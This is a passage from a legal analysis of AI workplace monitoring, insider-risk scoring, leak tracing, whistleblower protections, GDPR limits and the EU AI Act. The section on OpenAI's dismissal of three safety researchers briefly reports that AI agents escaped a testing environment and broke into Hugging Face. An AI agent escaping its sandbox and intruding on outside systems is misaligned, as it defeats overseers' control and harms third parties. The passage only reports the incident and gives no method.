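In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court has already let a similar claim about illness go forward. Job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed one applicant to argue that the software treats gaps in a work history, which often follow medical leave, as a stand-in for disability, according to Epstein Becker Green. The applicant has not yet proved this claim. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal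 Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from that state. Flight-risk vendors based there could face the same argument from employees elsewhere.

Whether using a score is age discrimination may depend on which fact the model uses. People in their sixties often leave to retire, but an employer that feeds age into the model and then refuses training to a 61-year-old with a high score is plainly discriminating by age. Using length of service is less clearly discriminatory. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that firing someone because a pension was about to vest is not automatically age discrimination, since a younger employee may have served longer than an older one. The Court left open whether an employer discriminates by age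 when it uses pension status as a substitute for age.

An employer can check for these problems by comparing the scores of people who took leave with those of similar colleagues who did not, and can then remove the inputs that cause the difference. An employee who sues may not get to see the comparison. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in the Workday case held that attorney-client privilege may protect some bias tests prepared at a lawyer's direction, but not the underlying data on how the tools performed.

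## Whistleblowing and the search for the source of a leak

US law gives much stronger protection to employees who report fraud than to those who look for another job, but reporting fraud leaves a more suspicious trail. An accountant who writes to the SEC about sales booked too early can leave much the same records as a thief would.

### Why a whistleblower's trail looks like theft

Regulators can do little with a bare accusation, so whistleblowers collect evidence. They also tend to hide what they are doing, because an employer that finds out could delete the files, cut off their access or fire them. Insider-risk software can treat much of what whistleblowers do as a warning sign.

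| What the accountant does | Why | How the software may score it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens sales files from other regions | To see whether the early booking was a one-off | Access that is unusual for the person or for colleagues in the same job |
| Copies spreadsheets to a USB stick or personal account | To keep the evidence if the employer removes it | Data theft |
| Moves conversations to a private messaging app | To stop the employer from reading them | An attempt to evade monitoring |
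| Reads a regulator's or newspaper's page for tips | To learn how to report | Contact with a sensitive type of website |
| Emails attachments to an outside address | To make the report | A DLP match |

Many whistleblowers complain to a manager before they go to a regulator. If the manager responds with a poor review, that can bring the whistleblower into scope for a policy like Purview's risky-user template. The software would then start scoring the whistleblower's downloads at about the time they began to collect evidence.

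An employer could exempt the SEC's email address from its rules, but this would help only people who report from a work account. If the accountant copies the files at the office and fills in the SEC's online form at home, the employer's logs show the copying but not the reason for it.

### How employers trace a leak

Insider-risk scoring looks for suspicious behavior among employees, while leak tracing works back from the leaked material to the people who could have released it. An investigator usually first establishes which version of a document an outsider obtained. If an article quotes a figure that appeared only in Tuesday's draft, the investigator can rule out people who saw only Monday's draft. Access logs then show who opened, printed or forwarded Tuesday's draft, and email records may show which of those people had been in touch with the reporter. Some organizations prepare for leaks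 by giving each recipient a copy with slightly different wording or hidden marks.

Compliance Week's *How modern investigations actually solve data leaks* (2026) says that many organizations assume they will never identify a leaker, although workplaces now document far more than they used to. The US government's 2017 case against Reality Winner, a contractor at the National Security Agency, shows how quickly these records can narrow a search. After The Intercept obtained a classified report, investigators found that six people had printed it and that only Winner among them had emailed the site from a work computer. She admitted the leak and later pleaded guilty. But her email reportedly asked for a podcast transcript and was unrelated to the report, so the same clue could as easily have led investigators to an innocent colleague who liked the podcast.

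Logs also miss some leakers. Someone who photographs a screen or hears the news in a meeting leaves little trace, so suspicion falls on people who opened the file in the ordinary way.

Language models can take over one of the slowest parts of a leak investigation, matching a news article to internal documents and chats. Reporters paraphrase, so searching for an article's exact words may find nothing, but a model can search by meaning. The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI does this with a custom version of ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team gives the model the text of a news article about the company's internal affairs. The model, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages, then suggests files or channels that contain the leaked information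 and shows who had access to them.

The account comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. As described, the tool lists people who could have known the leaked information. That list is a reasonable place to start an investigation but weak evidence against anyone on it. The tool could also point toward internal critics. If an article is about a safety problem, employees who had argued about that problem on Slack would be among those with the most matching messages, whether or not they had spoken to a reporter.

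### US protection against retaliation

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies, and of their subsidiaries and contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud or certain other frauds. An employee whose reasonable belief turns out to be wrong is still protected. The report must go to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with authority to investigate. An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and can win reinstatement and back pay.

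Employees under the Wright Line test need evidence of the employer's hostility, but these whistleblowers must show only that their report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the employee need not prove retaliatory intent. Trevor Murray, a research strategist, had accused UBS of pressing him to skew his research. An appeals court threw out his jury verdict again in 2025 because the trial judge had defined a contributing factor too loosely.

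Under the Labor Department's rules, an employer has enough knowledge for a retaliation claim if it knew or suspected that the employee had made a report. An alert reading "files sent to sec.gov" could easily create that suspicion, even if no one opens the email. California's general whistleblower law also covers employers that retaliate because they believe an employee "may disclose" information to the authorities. A California employer that fired someone over a high score on a model like Forcepoint's, which was built to detect whistleblowing, would have trouble arguing that the law did not apply.

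The Dodd-Frank Act lets employees who face retaliation sue directly in federal court for double back pay. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of what it collects if the sanctions exceed $1 million, and people can report anonymously through a lawyer. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited Dodd-Frank's retaliation protection to people who have reported to the SEC, so an accountant who tells only the finance director must rely on Sarbanes-Oxley.

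SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to obstruct a person who wants to contact SEC staff directly about a possible securities violation. It applies even if no one has lost a job. An employer breaks the rule if it enforces, or even threatens to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such contact. The SEC enforces the rule, and employees generally cannot sue under it.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes people immune from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover hacking into files or giving the secret to a newspaper.

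An employee may have to prove the immunity in court. Security cameras recorded an insurance manager leaving the office with boxes of documents, which he then gave to his lawyer. When the insurer sued him in *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), he argued that he was immune, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the claim because nothing yet showed what the documents contained or how he planned to use them. The judge ordered him to hand them over to the court.

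### Employers that looked for the whistleblower

In June 2016 Barclays received anonymous letters criticizing a recently hired senior executive. The chief executive, Jes Staley, a former colleague of the executive, asked the bank's security team to find out who wrote the letters. Compliance staff told him to stop. He tried again in July, mistakenly believing the bank had cleared it. The security team got help from a US law enforcement agency but never identified the author. Staley said he had wanted to protect a colleague from an unfair personal attack.

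In May 2018 two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Staley a total of £642,430. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, and that he should have kept his distance from a complaint in which he had a personal interest. They did not find that he lacked integrity. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000. In December 2018 New York's Department of Financial Services fined the bank $15 million over its handling of the matter.

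Staley's search failed because the letters came on paper and the bank's security team had little to compare them with. A language model could now compare an anonymous letter's style and subject with years of staff email. The Barclays penalties suggest that an executive could be punished for requesting this comparison, even if it identified no one.

The SEC has punished a similar search under Rule 21F-17. When the agency asked HomeStreet, a Seattle bank, for documents in 2015, managers assumed that someone had complained and began asking employees whether they had contacted the SEC. The bank also suggested to one person it suspected of complaining that it might refuse to pay their legal costs. HomeStreet paid $500,000 in 2017 to settle this charge and others about its accounting.

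Identifying a whistleblower to colleagues can count as retaliation. Anthony Menendez, an accountant at Halliburton, complained about the company's accounting to its audit committee and, confidentially, to the SEC. When the SEC opened an inquiry, Halliburton's general counsel guessed that Menendez was the source and named him in an email telling colleagues to preserve documents. Colleagues then avoided him. In 2014 the Fifth Circuit upheld a $30,000 award to Menendez under Sarbanes-Oxley, although Halliburton had not fired him or cut his pay.

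### The NS8 case and its dissent

The case closest to insider-risk monitoring involved NS8, a Las Vegas company that sold fraud-detection software. In April 2022 the SEC (2022) announced a settlement with David Hansen, a co-founder and former chief information officer. An employee had told Hansen and others in August 2019 that NS8 was overstating its number of paying customers. The chief executive later admitted using false financial data to raise over $123 million and personally received about $17.5 million of it, according to the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2022).

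The employee, who had already sent a tip to the SEC, threatened to tell customers and investors if NS8 did not correct the numbers. The chief executive cut the employee's administrator rights on one system but left read-only access "so it looks like an error". Hansen said he could watch the employee's activity on the company laptop "if we care". He then used an administrative account to get into the laptop and left it, with its password, in the chief executive's office. That day, someone used passwords saved on the laptop to open the employee's personal accounts. The chief executive fired the employee later that week. Hansen paid $97,523 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

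Commissioner Hester Peirce voted against the settlement. *Statement in the Matter of David Hansen* (Peirce, 2022) argues that Hansen did not block the employee from communicating with the SEC. The employee had submitted the tip a month earlier, and the order did not show that Hansen knew about it. At most, Peirce argued, Hansen's actions affected what the employee could tell the agency, not whether the employee could talk to it. The rule covers only communication with the SEC, and this employee had also threatened to disclose data to customers and investors. Limiting access to sensitive data is a normal part of cybersecurity, and Peirce worried that a broad reading of the rule would make it legally risky.

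Peirce is persuasive about the missing evidence of knowledge. Her argument about access is weaker, because whistleblowers often keep supplying documents and answering questions after their first tip, and an employer can stop them by cutting off their access to files. It also matters that someone went into the employee's personal accounts, which wasn't necessary to protect company data, although the order did not identify who.

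An automatic restriction would be harder for the SEC to challenge. If Adaptive Protection blocks file sharing for anyone who makes a large download, the employer can say that blocking a particular employee had nothing to do with a report. The employer's position would be closer to Hansen's if a manager heard the employee's concerns and then raised the employee's risk level by hand. Because Hansen settled, no court has ruled on the SEC's reading of the facts in that case.

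### Agreements that discourage reports

The SEC has used Rule 21F-17 mostly against contracts, and its largest penalties have come from those cases.

| Company | Year | Penalty | What the agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, an engineering contractor | 2015 | $130,000 | Witnesses in internal investigations needed the legal department's approval before discussing them |
| Activision Blizzard, a video game maker | 2023 | $35 million, including a separate charge about its disclosure controls | Departing staff had to tell the company if the SEC asked them for information |
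| D. E. Shaw, a hedge fund manager | 2023 | $10 million | Staff could not give confidential information to outsiders, and some leavers had to state that they had filed no complaint with a government agency |
| J.P. Morgan Securities, a brokerage | 2024 | $18 million | Clients who received settlements could answer the SEC's questions but could not contact it themselves |

These four cases were about the wording of agreements and did not depend on monitoring. Of the others, only NS8 involved access to an employee's computer. No published account of these cases, including Barclays, HomeStreet and Halliburton, mentions AI.

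The KBR case is still relevant to monitoring software. The SEC charged KBR even though it knew of no employee whom the company's wording had actually stopped from reporting. DLP software can display a warning when someone attaches a confidential file to an outside email. If the accountant tries to email the spreadsheets to the SEC and sees a warning that sending them may lead to dismissal, the employer has made much the same threat as KBR. The SEC does not appear to have brought such a case, and an employer could reduce the risk by adding a sentence to the warning about the right to contact regulators.

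### Employees who take documents as evidence

An employer that fires a whistleblower often says it did so because the employee took documents, not because the employee reported anything. Courts then have to decide how much copying the law excuses.

Charles Erhart was an internal auditor at BofI, an online bank in San Diego. He copied bank records, including some that contained customer information, and reported suspected violations to regulators. He sued for retaliation in 2015, and the bank sued him for breaching his contract and taking its data. In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), the court refused to reject Erhart's whistleblower defenses before trial. It reasoned that public policy could excuse taking documents if they were reasonably related to his report, and that whether they were related depended on the facts. In 2022 a jury awarded Erhart $1.5 million.

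Employers have good arguments against giving whistleblowers a broad right to copy company files. A bank has to protect its customers' data from careless auditors as well as from hackers, and it may have to notify every customer whose Social Security number has ended up on an employee's home computer. Confidentiality agreements would mean little if anyone could excuse a mass download by naming a suspected violation afterward. An employee could also tell the SEC which files to demand instead of copying them. The usual reply is that the employer might destroy the files first, and that a regulator that receives thousands of tips will take one more seriously if it comes with documents.

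Several courts have sided with employers against employees who copied files. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld a contract claim against an employee who copied almost 11 gigabytes of data, because she could not justify taking so much. In *Netter v. Barnes* (2018), a discrimination case, the Fourth Circuit held that a sheriff's office could fire a supervisor who copied colleagues' confidential personnel files for her complaint, because copying them broke a state law. In *Vannoy v. Celanese* (2011), by contrast, the Labor Department's review board would not treat copying as automatically unprotected, even though the employee had sent himself a file with the Social Security numbers of about 1,600 people.

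In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), another discrimination case, the Sixth Circuit listed the relevant factors: how the employee got the documents, who received them, what was in them, why the employee handed them over, what the employer's privacy policy said, and whether the employee could have preserved the evidence some other way.

The accountant is in a strong position under this test because the accountant opened the sales files as part of the job, copied only the spreadsheets that showed the early booking, and sent them only to the SEC. The employer's DLP log would help prove this, because it records which files the accountant copied and where the accountant sent them. Such a log would weaken the case of an employee who had copied a whole drive.

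Whether a disclosure is legally protected can depend entirely on who receives it. Two Boeing auditors who thought the company was pressuring staff over its financial controls gave information to a Seattle newspaper. Boeing's investigators examined their work computers and email, and the company fired them. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Boeing because Sarbanes-Oxley does not list the press among the recipients of protected reports.

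### Confidentiality and documents in Europe

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 comes closer to a rule against tracing. It covers reports about breaches of EU law in areas such as financial services, product safety, the environment and data protection. Without the reporter's explicit consent, those who receive a report may not reveal the reporter's identity to anyone beyond the staff authorized to handle reports. The same applies to any information from which the identity could be deduced. National authorities and courts can require disclosure in some investigations.

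Member states must penalize people who breach this confidentiality, hinder a report or retaliate. A security analyst who searched a company's reporting-channel mailbox to learn who had complained would probably violate the Directive. An administrator who let a triage agent summarize that mailbox for the security team might also violate it.

The Directive protects reporters who take documents more than most US rulings do. A reporter is not liable for acquiring or accessing the information reported, unless the way they did so was itself a crime. The preamble's examples of protected conduct include copying documents in breach of a contract, reading a co-worker's email, and opening files that the person does not normally use at work. Insider-risk software would assign a risk score to all of these. Hacking remains a matter for national criminal law.

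Under the Directive, once an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal, the employer must prove that it acted for properly justified reasons. The Directive protects reports to the press only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger.

In the UK, which left the EU before the Directive took effect, a 1998 law protects workers who disclose wrongdoing in the public interest. British courts treat the disclosure separately from how the worker obtained the information. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer network to show that it was insecure, then told the head teacher. The Court of Appeal held that the school could discipline him for the break-in because it had not punished him for reporting the flaw.

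### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In the fall of 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on AI safety. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1. In July, OpenAI had revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

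OpenAI said that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said that the mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluator, and a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

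The researchers gave different accounts of what the company had told them. Korbak said OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, but only verbally and without details. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email.

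Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that they had followed the company norms in place at the time. They wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but IT did not, so the executive's messages stayed mixed with her own. When she accidentally clicked on a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking to The Information for an article about OpenAI's Astra model and said they did not know who had.

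Monitoring in a broad sense appears to have played a part in the firings, though the public record does not show that insider-risk software did. OpenAI reportedly fired the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). The reports do not explain what made the company suspicious, who checked the phones, or whether the researchers agreed to the check. None of them connects the firings to the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI reportedly uses to trace leaks.

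Disappearing messages are ambiguous evidence and do not by themselves show that anyone disclosed a secret. OpenAI could reasonably object if staff used them to discuss a sensitive investigation, since it could not check what they had shared. But many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, and Redwood was one of the groups that OpenAI had invited to examine the incident.

In an October 29 letter to OpenAI, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas called the three fired researchers "apparent whistleblowers." They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them, and requested answers by November 13.

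### Laws for people who work on AI

The researchers' case does not fit existing whistleblower laws well. METR and Redwood are not government agencies, and the letter to OpenAI's committees does not say that any of the three reported a violation of law before the company fired them. The researchers could argue that they raised safety concerns with managers, which California law protects if the employee reasonably believes the company is breaking a law. They would still have to show that raising those concerns contributed to their dismissals.

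California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger breaks no other law, or that the developer has violated the act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not reports to an outside evaluator.

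From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the Act. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public. It would cover reports to regulators, Congress and people inside the company, and employers could not use a contract to waive that protection. If Korbak had told METR something that OpenAI considered confidential, he would need to show that doing so was part of his job, because none of these laws names evaluators as people he could report to.

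## Data protection, notice and AI laws that limit monitoring

Labor and whistleblower laws mostly matter once an employer has singled someone out. Data-protection law applies earlier, as soon as software scans a message, whatever the message is about. In the EU and the UK, an employer must be able to justify the scanning itself. In most US states, it mainly has to make sure employees expect to be monitored, and a sentence in the staff handbook is often enough.

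### What the GDPR asks of an employer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person. A work chat message is information about its writer and often about the colleagues it mentions. Replacing their names with codes (pseudonymization) reduces the risk to them, but the GDPR still applies because the employer can match the codes back to the names.

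An employer first needs one of the six lawful bases for monitoring listed in the regulation. Consent rarely works, because an employee who fears the consequences of refusing cannot choose freely. Most employers instead rely on their "legitimate interests", which requires that they have a genuine aim, that the monitoring is necessary to achieve it, and that the employees' interests do not outweigh it.

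A DLP rule that stops files full of card numbers from leaving the company should pass, because its aim is clear and nobody has to read a conversation. A language model that reads all staff chat for signs of unhappiness may also have a legitimate aim, such as preventing sabotage, but the employer would have to explain why it couldn't restrict access to critical systems or check file logs instead. The model's error rate also counts against using it, since most of the people it flags may be innocent.

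The GDPR also limits what an employer may do with data it already has. In a recommendation on web filters, the French data-protection regulator, CNIL (2026), accepts that an employer may filter traffic to protect its systems or block illegal sites, but the employer may not reuse the data for incompatible purposes or let the filtering become excessive surveillance of staff. According to Mondaq, the CNIL wants filter logs kept for between six months and a year, with a specific justification for anything longer. The recommendation covers web logs, but Purview's option to store copies of flagged messages for seven years would also raise the question of whether such long retention is justified.

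An employer must write an impact assessment before starting any monitoring likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and safeguards. The CNIL's list of cases that always require an assessment includes DLP software that analyzes outgoing email to detect leaks. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the employer must consult the regulator before monitoring begins. Breaking the GDPR's main rules can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

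### Union membership and automated scores

The GDPR forbids using data that reveals trade union membership, political opinions, religion, health and a few other matters, unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, legal claims and duties under employment law, but not legitimate interests. None of the exceptions obviously covers a general search for unhappy staff.

The EU's Court of Justice reads this ban broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, it held that the ban covers information that reveals such a fact only indirectly, as a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, "See you at the branch meeting on Thursday" may reveal union membership. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban applies to the whole set. Both rulings create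 a problem for an employer that scans all chat, because it can't know which messages reveal membership until it has processed them. The engineer's message comparing $94,000 with $108,000 would not count as sensitive, because pay is not on the list.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A dismissal clearly has such effects. A week without permission to share files probably doesn't, though a long lockout might.

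An employer can't always avoid Article 22 by having a manager approve the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold scores to banks, the Court of Justice held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A vendor that supplies risk scores could be in a similar position if its customers nearly always follow them. The ruling applies less clearly when the employer runs the software itself, because the same company then produces the score and makes the decision.

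An employee can also ask how a score was calculated. A mobile operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh that claim. Microsoft lists risk factors without their weights, which might not be a sufficient explanation.

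### The Bărbulescu criteria

Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer in Bucharest whose employer asked him to set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week. It then showed him 45 pages of transcripts, including exchanges with his fiancée and brother about his health and sex life, and fired him.

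In 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held, by eleven votes to six, that Romania's courts had failed to protect his right to respect for private life and correspondence. The judges said that an employer's rules cannot reduce private social life at work to nothing. They told national courts to consider:

- whether the employer told the employee in advance that it might monitor communications, and how
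- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results
- what reasons it had, with weightier reasons needed for reading content than for logging traffic
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its stated purpose
- what safeguards the employee had, above all against the employer reading content without prior warning

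The ban on personal use did not decide the case, because Bărbulescu's employer had not told him how extensive the monitoring would be or that it might read the content of his messages. A handbook that says only "we may monitor our systems" also omits both points.

The criteria can permit targeted investigations. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019) the same court accepted a supermarket's use of hidden cameras for ten days, after stock losses had given it reasonable suspicion of serious theft. The criteria apply to countries in the Council of Europe, including the UK.

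### Works councils and their veto

Many European countries give employees a collective say over monitoring, and Germany's is the strongest. A German works council, which staff can elect in workplaces with at least five permanent employees, has a right of co-determination over technical devices intended to monitor employees' behavior or performance. The Federal Labor Court applies this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so ordinary email software can qualify. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. An employer that goes ahead without an agreement or a committee decision risks an injunction. A works council that has to assess an AI system can bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

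An agreement with a works council does not make unlawful monitoring lawful. In December 2024 the Court of Justice held that workplace agreements must fully comply with the GDPR and that judges may check whether they do. The case concerned a German employer that loaded staff records into Workday, an HR system, to test it, and sent more data than its works agreement allowed. In May 2025 the Federal Labor Court awarded €200 to the employee who sued.

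In France the equivalent body must be informed and consulted but has no veto. The Labor Code also requires the employer to tell each employee about the monitoring and keep it proportionate (Eurofound, 2023). Consultation can still delay a project. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's rollout of AI tools because the company had begun using them before its council had finished giving its opinion. Hidden monitoring is allowed only in limited cases. It must be temporary, and the employer must show why secrecy was necessary (Flichy Grangé, *The French Data Privacy Authority (CNIL) imposes a 100 000€ fine*, 2025).

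French law also protects personal messages on work equipment, but employees have to mark them as private. Filing mail under "my documents" or in a folder named with their initials is not enough, according to the regulator's fact sheet on workplace IT, CNIL (2018). A human investigator can leave marked messages unopened, but software that scans every message has to be configured to skip them.

### The UK regulator's guidance

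The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but no British body has a German works council's power of veto. The main detailed guide is *Employment practices and data protection: monitoring workers*, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published in October 2023. In it, the ICO tells employers to choose the least intrusive means, to expect that consent will usually be invalid, and to carry out an impact assessment before monitoring emails and messages. It also says employers should monitor secretly only in exceptional cases, such as when telling staff would hinder the detection of a suspected crime. In the ICO's accompanying survey, 70 percent of people said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive.

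Regulations from 2018 let businesses intercept messages on their own systems for purposes such as detecting crime or unauthorized use, provided they make all reasonable efforts to inform the users.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then loosened two relevant rules. Since February 2026, UK organizations may make significant decisions about people by automated means if they tell the person, let the person object and offer human review. Tighter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data such as union membership. The Act also created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, including preventing and detecting crime, that organizations need not balance against the person's interests. The processing must still be necessary for the listed purpose, and detecting disgruntlement is not in itself detecting crime.

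### Fines, and what the employers had collected

European regulators have fined employers heavily for monitoring staff, but few of the best-known cases involved messages.

| Employer | Regulator and date | Fine | What the employer had used |
|---|---|---|---|
| H&M, Nuremberg service center | Hamburg, October 2020 | €35.3 million | Managers' notes on staff illnesses, families and beliefs |
| Budapest Bank | Hungary, 2022 | 250 million forints, then about €650,000 | Recorded customer-service calls |
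| Amazon France Logistique | France, December 2023 | €32 million | Warehouse scanner data |
| An unnamed real estate company | France, December 2024 | €40,000 | Screenshots, inactivity counts and video |
| Lombardy regional government | Italy, April 2025 | €50,000 | Email metadata and web logs |
| Autostrade per l'Italia, a motorway operator | Italy, May 2025 | €420,000 | Facebook posts and private Messenger and WhatsApp chats |
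| La Samaritaine, a Paris department store | France, September 2025 | €100,000 | Hidden cameras |

At H&M, supervisors interviewed staff who returned from holiday or sick leave and wrote down symptoms and diagnoses. They also recorded what they learned in corridor conversations. Up to 50 managers could read the notes, and the company used them in employment decisions. Employees found out in October 2019, when a configuration error opened the files to the whole company for a few hours. The notes were kept on a shared drive, but the profiles had much in common with those that insider-risk products compile.

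The €32 million Amazon fine concerned handheld scanners that measured workers' speed and idle time. The regulator's page, CNIL's *Travail*, dates the fine to December 27, 2023. Amazon disputed the decision, so the amount may not be final. HRreview's *Amazon fined millions for ‘excessive’ worker surveillance* reports that the CNIL also criticized the security of the company's video surveillance.

The real estate case is the closest match to office monitoring software. The company tracked some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022 (Arthur Cox, 2025). DPO Consulting's *Vidéosurveillance des salariés* adds that the program counted periods of supposed "inactivity" and took regular screenshots. A screenshot can capture a chat window, but the CNIL objected to disproportionate surveillance of activity.

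The two Italian cases came closest to communication monitoring. Lombardy had stored technical records of staff emails, such as sender, recipient and time, without first agreeing safeguards with unions as Italian law requires. Autostrade disciplined an employee using the content of her private chats. Colleagues and a third party had given the company the messages, which it had not obtained by scanning. The regulator still held that receiving the messages did not entitle the company to use them. An investigator who is sent a screenshot of an organizer's group chat would face the same objection.

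Budapest Bank used software to analyze recorded calls for emotion. The regulator found that the bank had broken several GDPR rules and ordered it to stop, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. None of the seven cases involved a model that read staff chat.

Most fines for employee monitoring in France are modest. The French regulator, CNIL, issued 83 sanctions in 2025, with fines totaling €486,839,500, and named employee monitoring among the main subjects, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026). Sixteen of the 83 concerned workplace cameras, with fines between €5,000 and €100,000, according to L&E Global's *France* (2026). Even at €100,000 each, those sixteen fines would make up about a third of one percent of the total.

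Most of these decisions now go through a fast-track procedure that caps fines at €20,000 and keeps the employer's name secret. Captain Compliance's *CNIL Steps Up Enforcement with 23 New Sanctions Under Simplified Procedure* reports that many of the 2026 decisions again involved cameras pointed at staff. A fine of that size matters little to a large employer, though an order to switch off a system could cost it more. On July 9, 2026, the CNIL adopted guidance for public and private employers that use tools to monitor staff activity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Commission on Informatics and Liberty adopted guidance on employer monitoring*.

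### Whether the EU AI Act treats risk scoring as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules for the software itself. It bans a few uses and sets requirements for those it classes as "high-risk". The high-risk list in Annex III includes AI systems intended to help decide promotions or dismissals, to allocate tasks according to personal traits, or to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers.

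The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) can be read as putting insider-risk scoring on that list or leaving it off. The draft defines behavior to include "adherence or potential adherence to workplace rules" and gives employee risk profiling as its example. It also mentions engagement with trade unions. But the next paragraph excludes systems that an employer uses "purely and exclusively" for medical or safety reasons or to protect property and company assets, and vendors will naturally describe insider-risk software as protecting company assets.

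The word "exclusively" is a serious obstacle to that argument. A DLP rule that blocks card numbers only protects assets, but a product that starts scoring people after a poor performance review, counts their heated messages and sends the case to HR also judges their conduct. The exclusion for tools that meet legal duties, such as logging trades to detect market abuse, has the same limit, so a brokerage that reuses its compliance archive to assess staff would lose that exclusion.

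Several other passages close off ways around the classification:

- Adding a human reviewer does not change the class. An exemption exists for narrow or preparatory tasks, but a system that profiles people cannot use it.
- The Commission treats linked AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. A vendor could not call its classifier, its score and its triage agent three harmless tools.
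- A system that warns only the employee, for instance about a wrong recipient, stays outside. The same warning copied to a security team does not get that benefit.

A tool's risk class under the EU AI Act depends on the purpose the vendor declares. If a vendor sells a tool for protecting files and an employer uses it to evaluate staff, the Act can shift the vendor's duties to the employer.

The Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026, and took comments until June 23. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that there was no formal timetable for adopting the draft and that it will not be binding even when final. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

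*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules for employment systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Vendors will then have to manage risks, test accuracy and document how their systems work. Employers will have to assign competent human overseers, keep logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using a system. Anyone harmed by a decision that relied on the system will be able to ask for an explanation. Systems already on the market by the start date will be largely exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to release products early.

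### Why the ban on emotion recognition misses text

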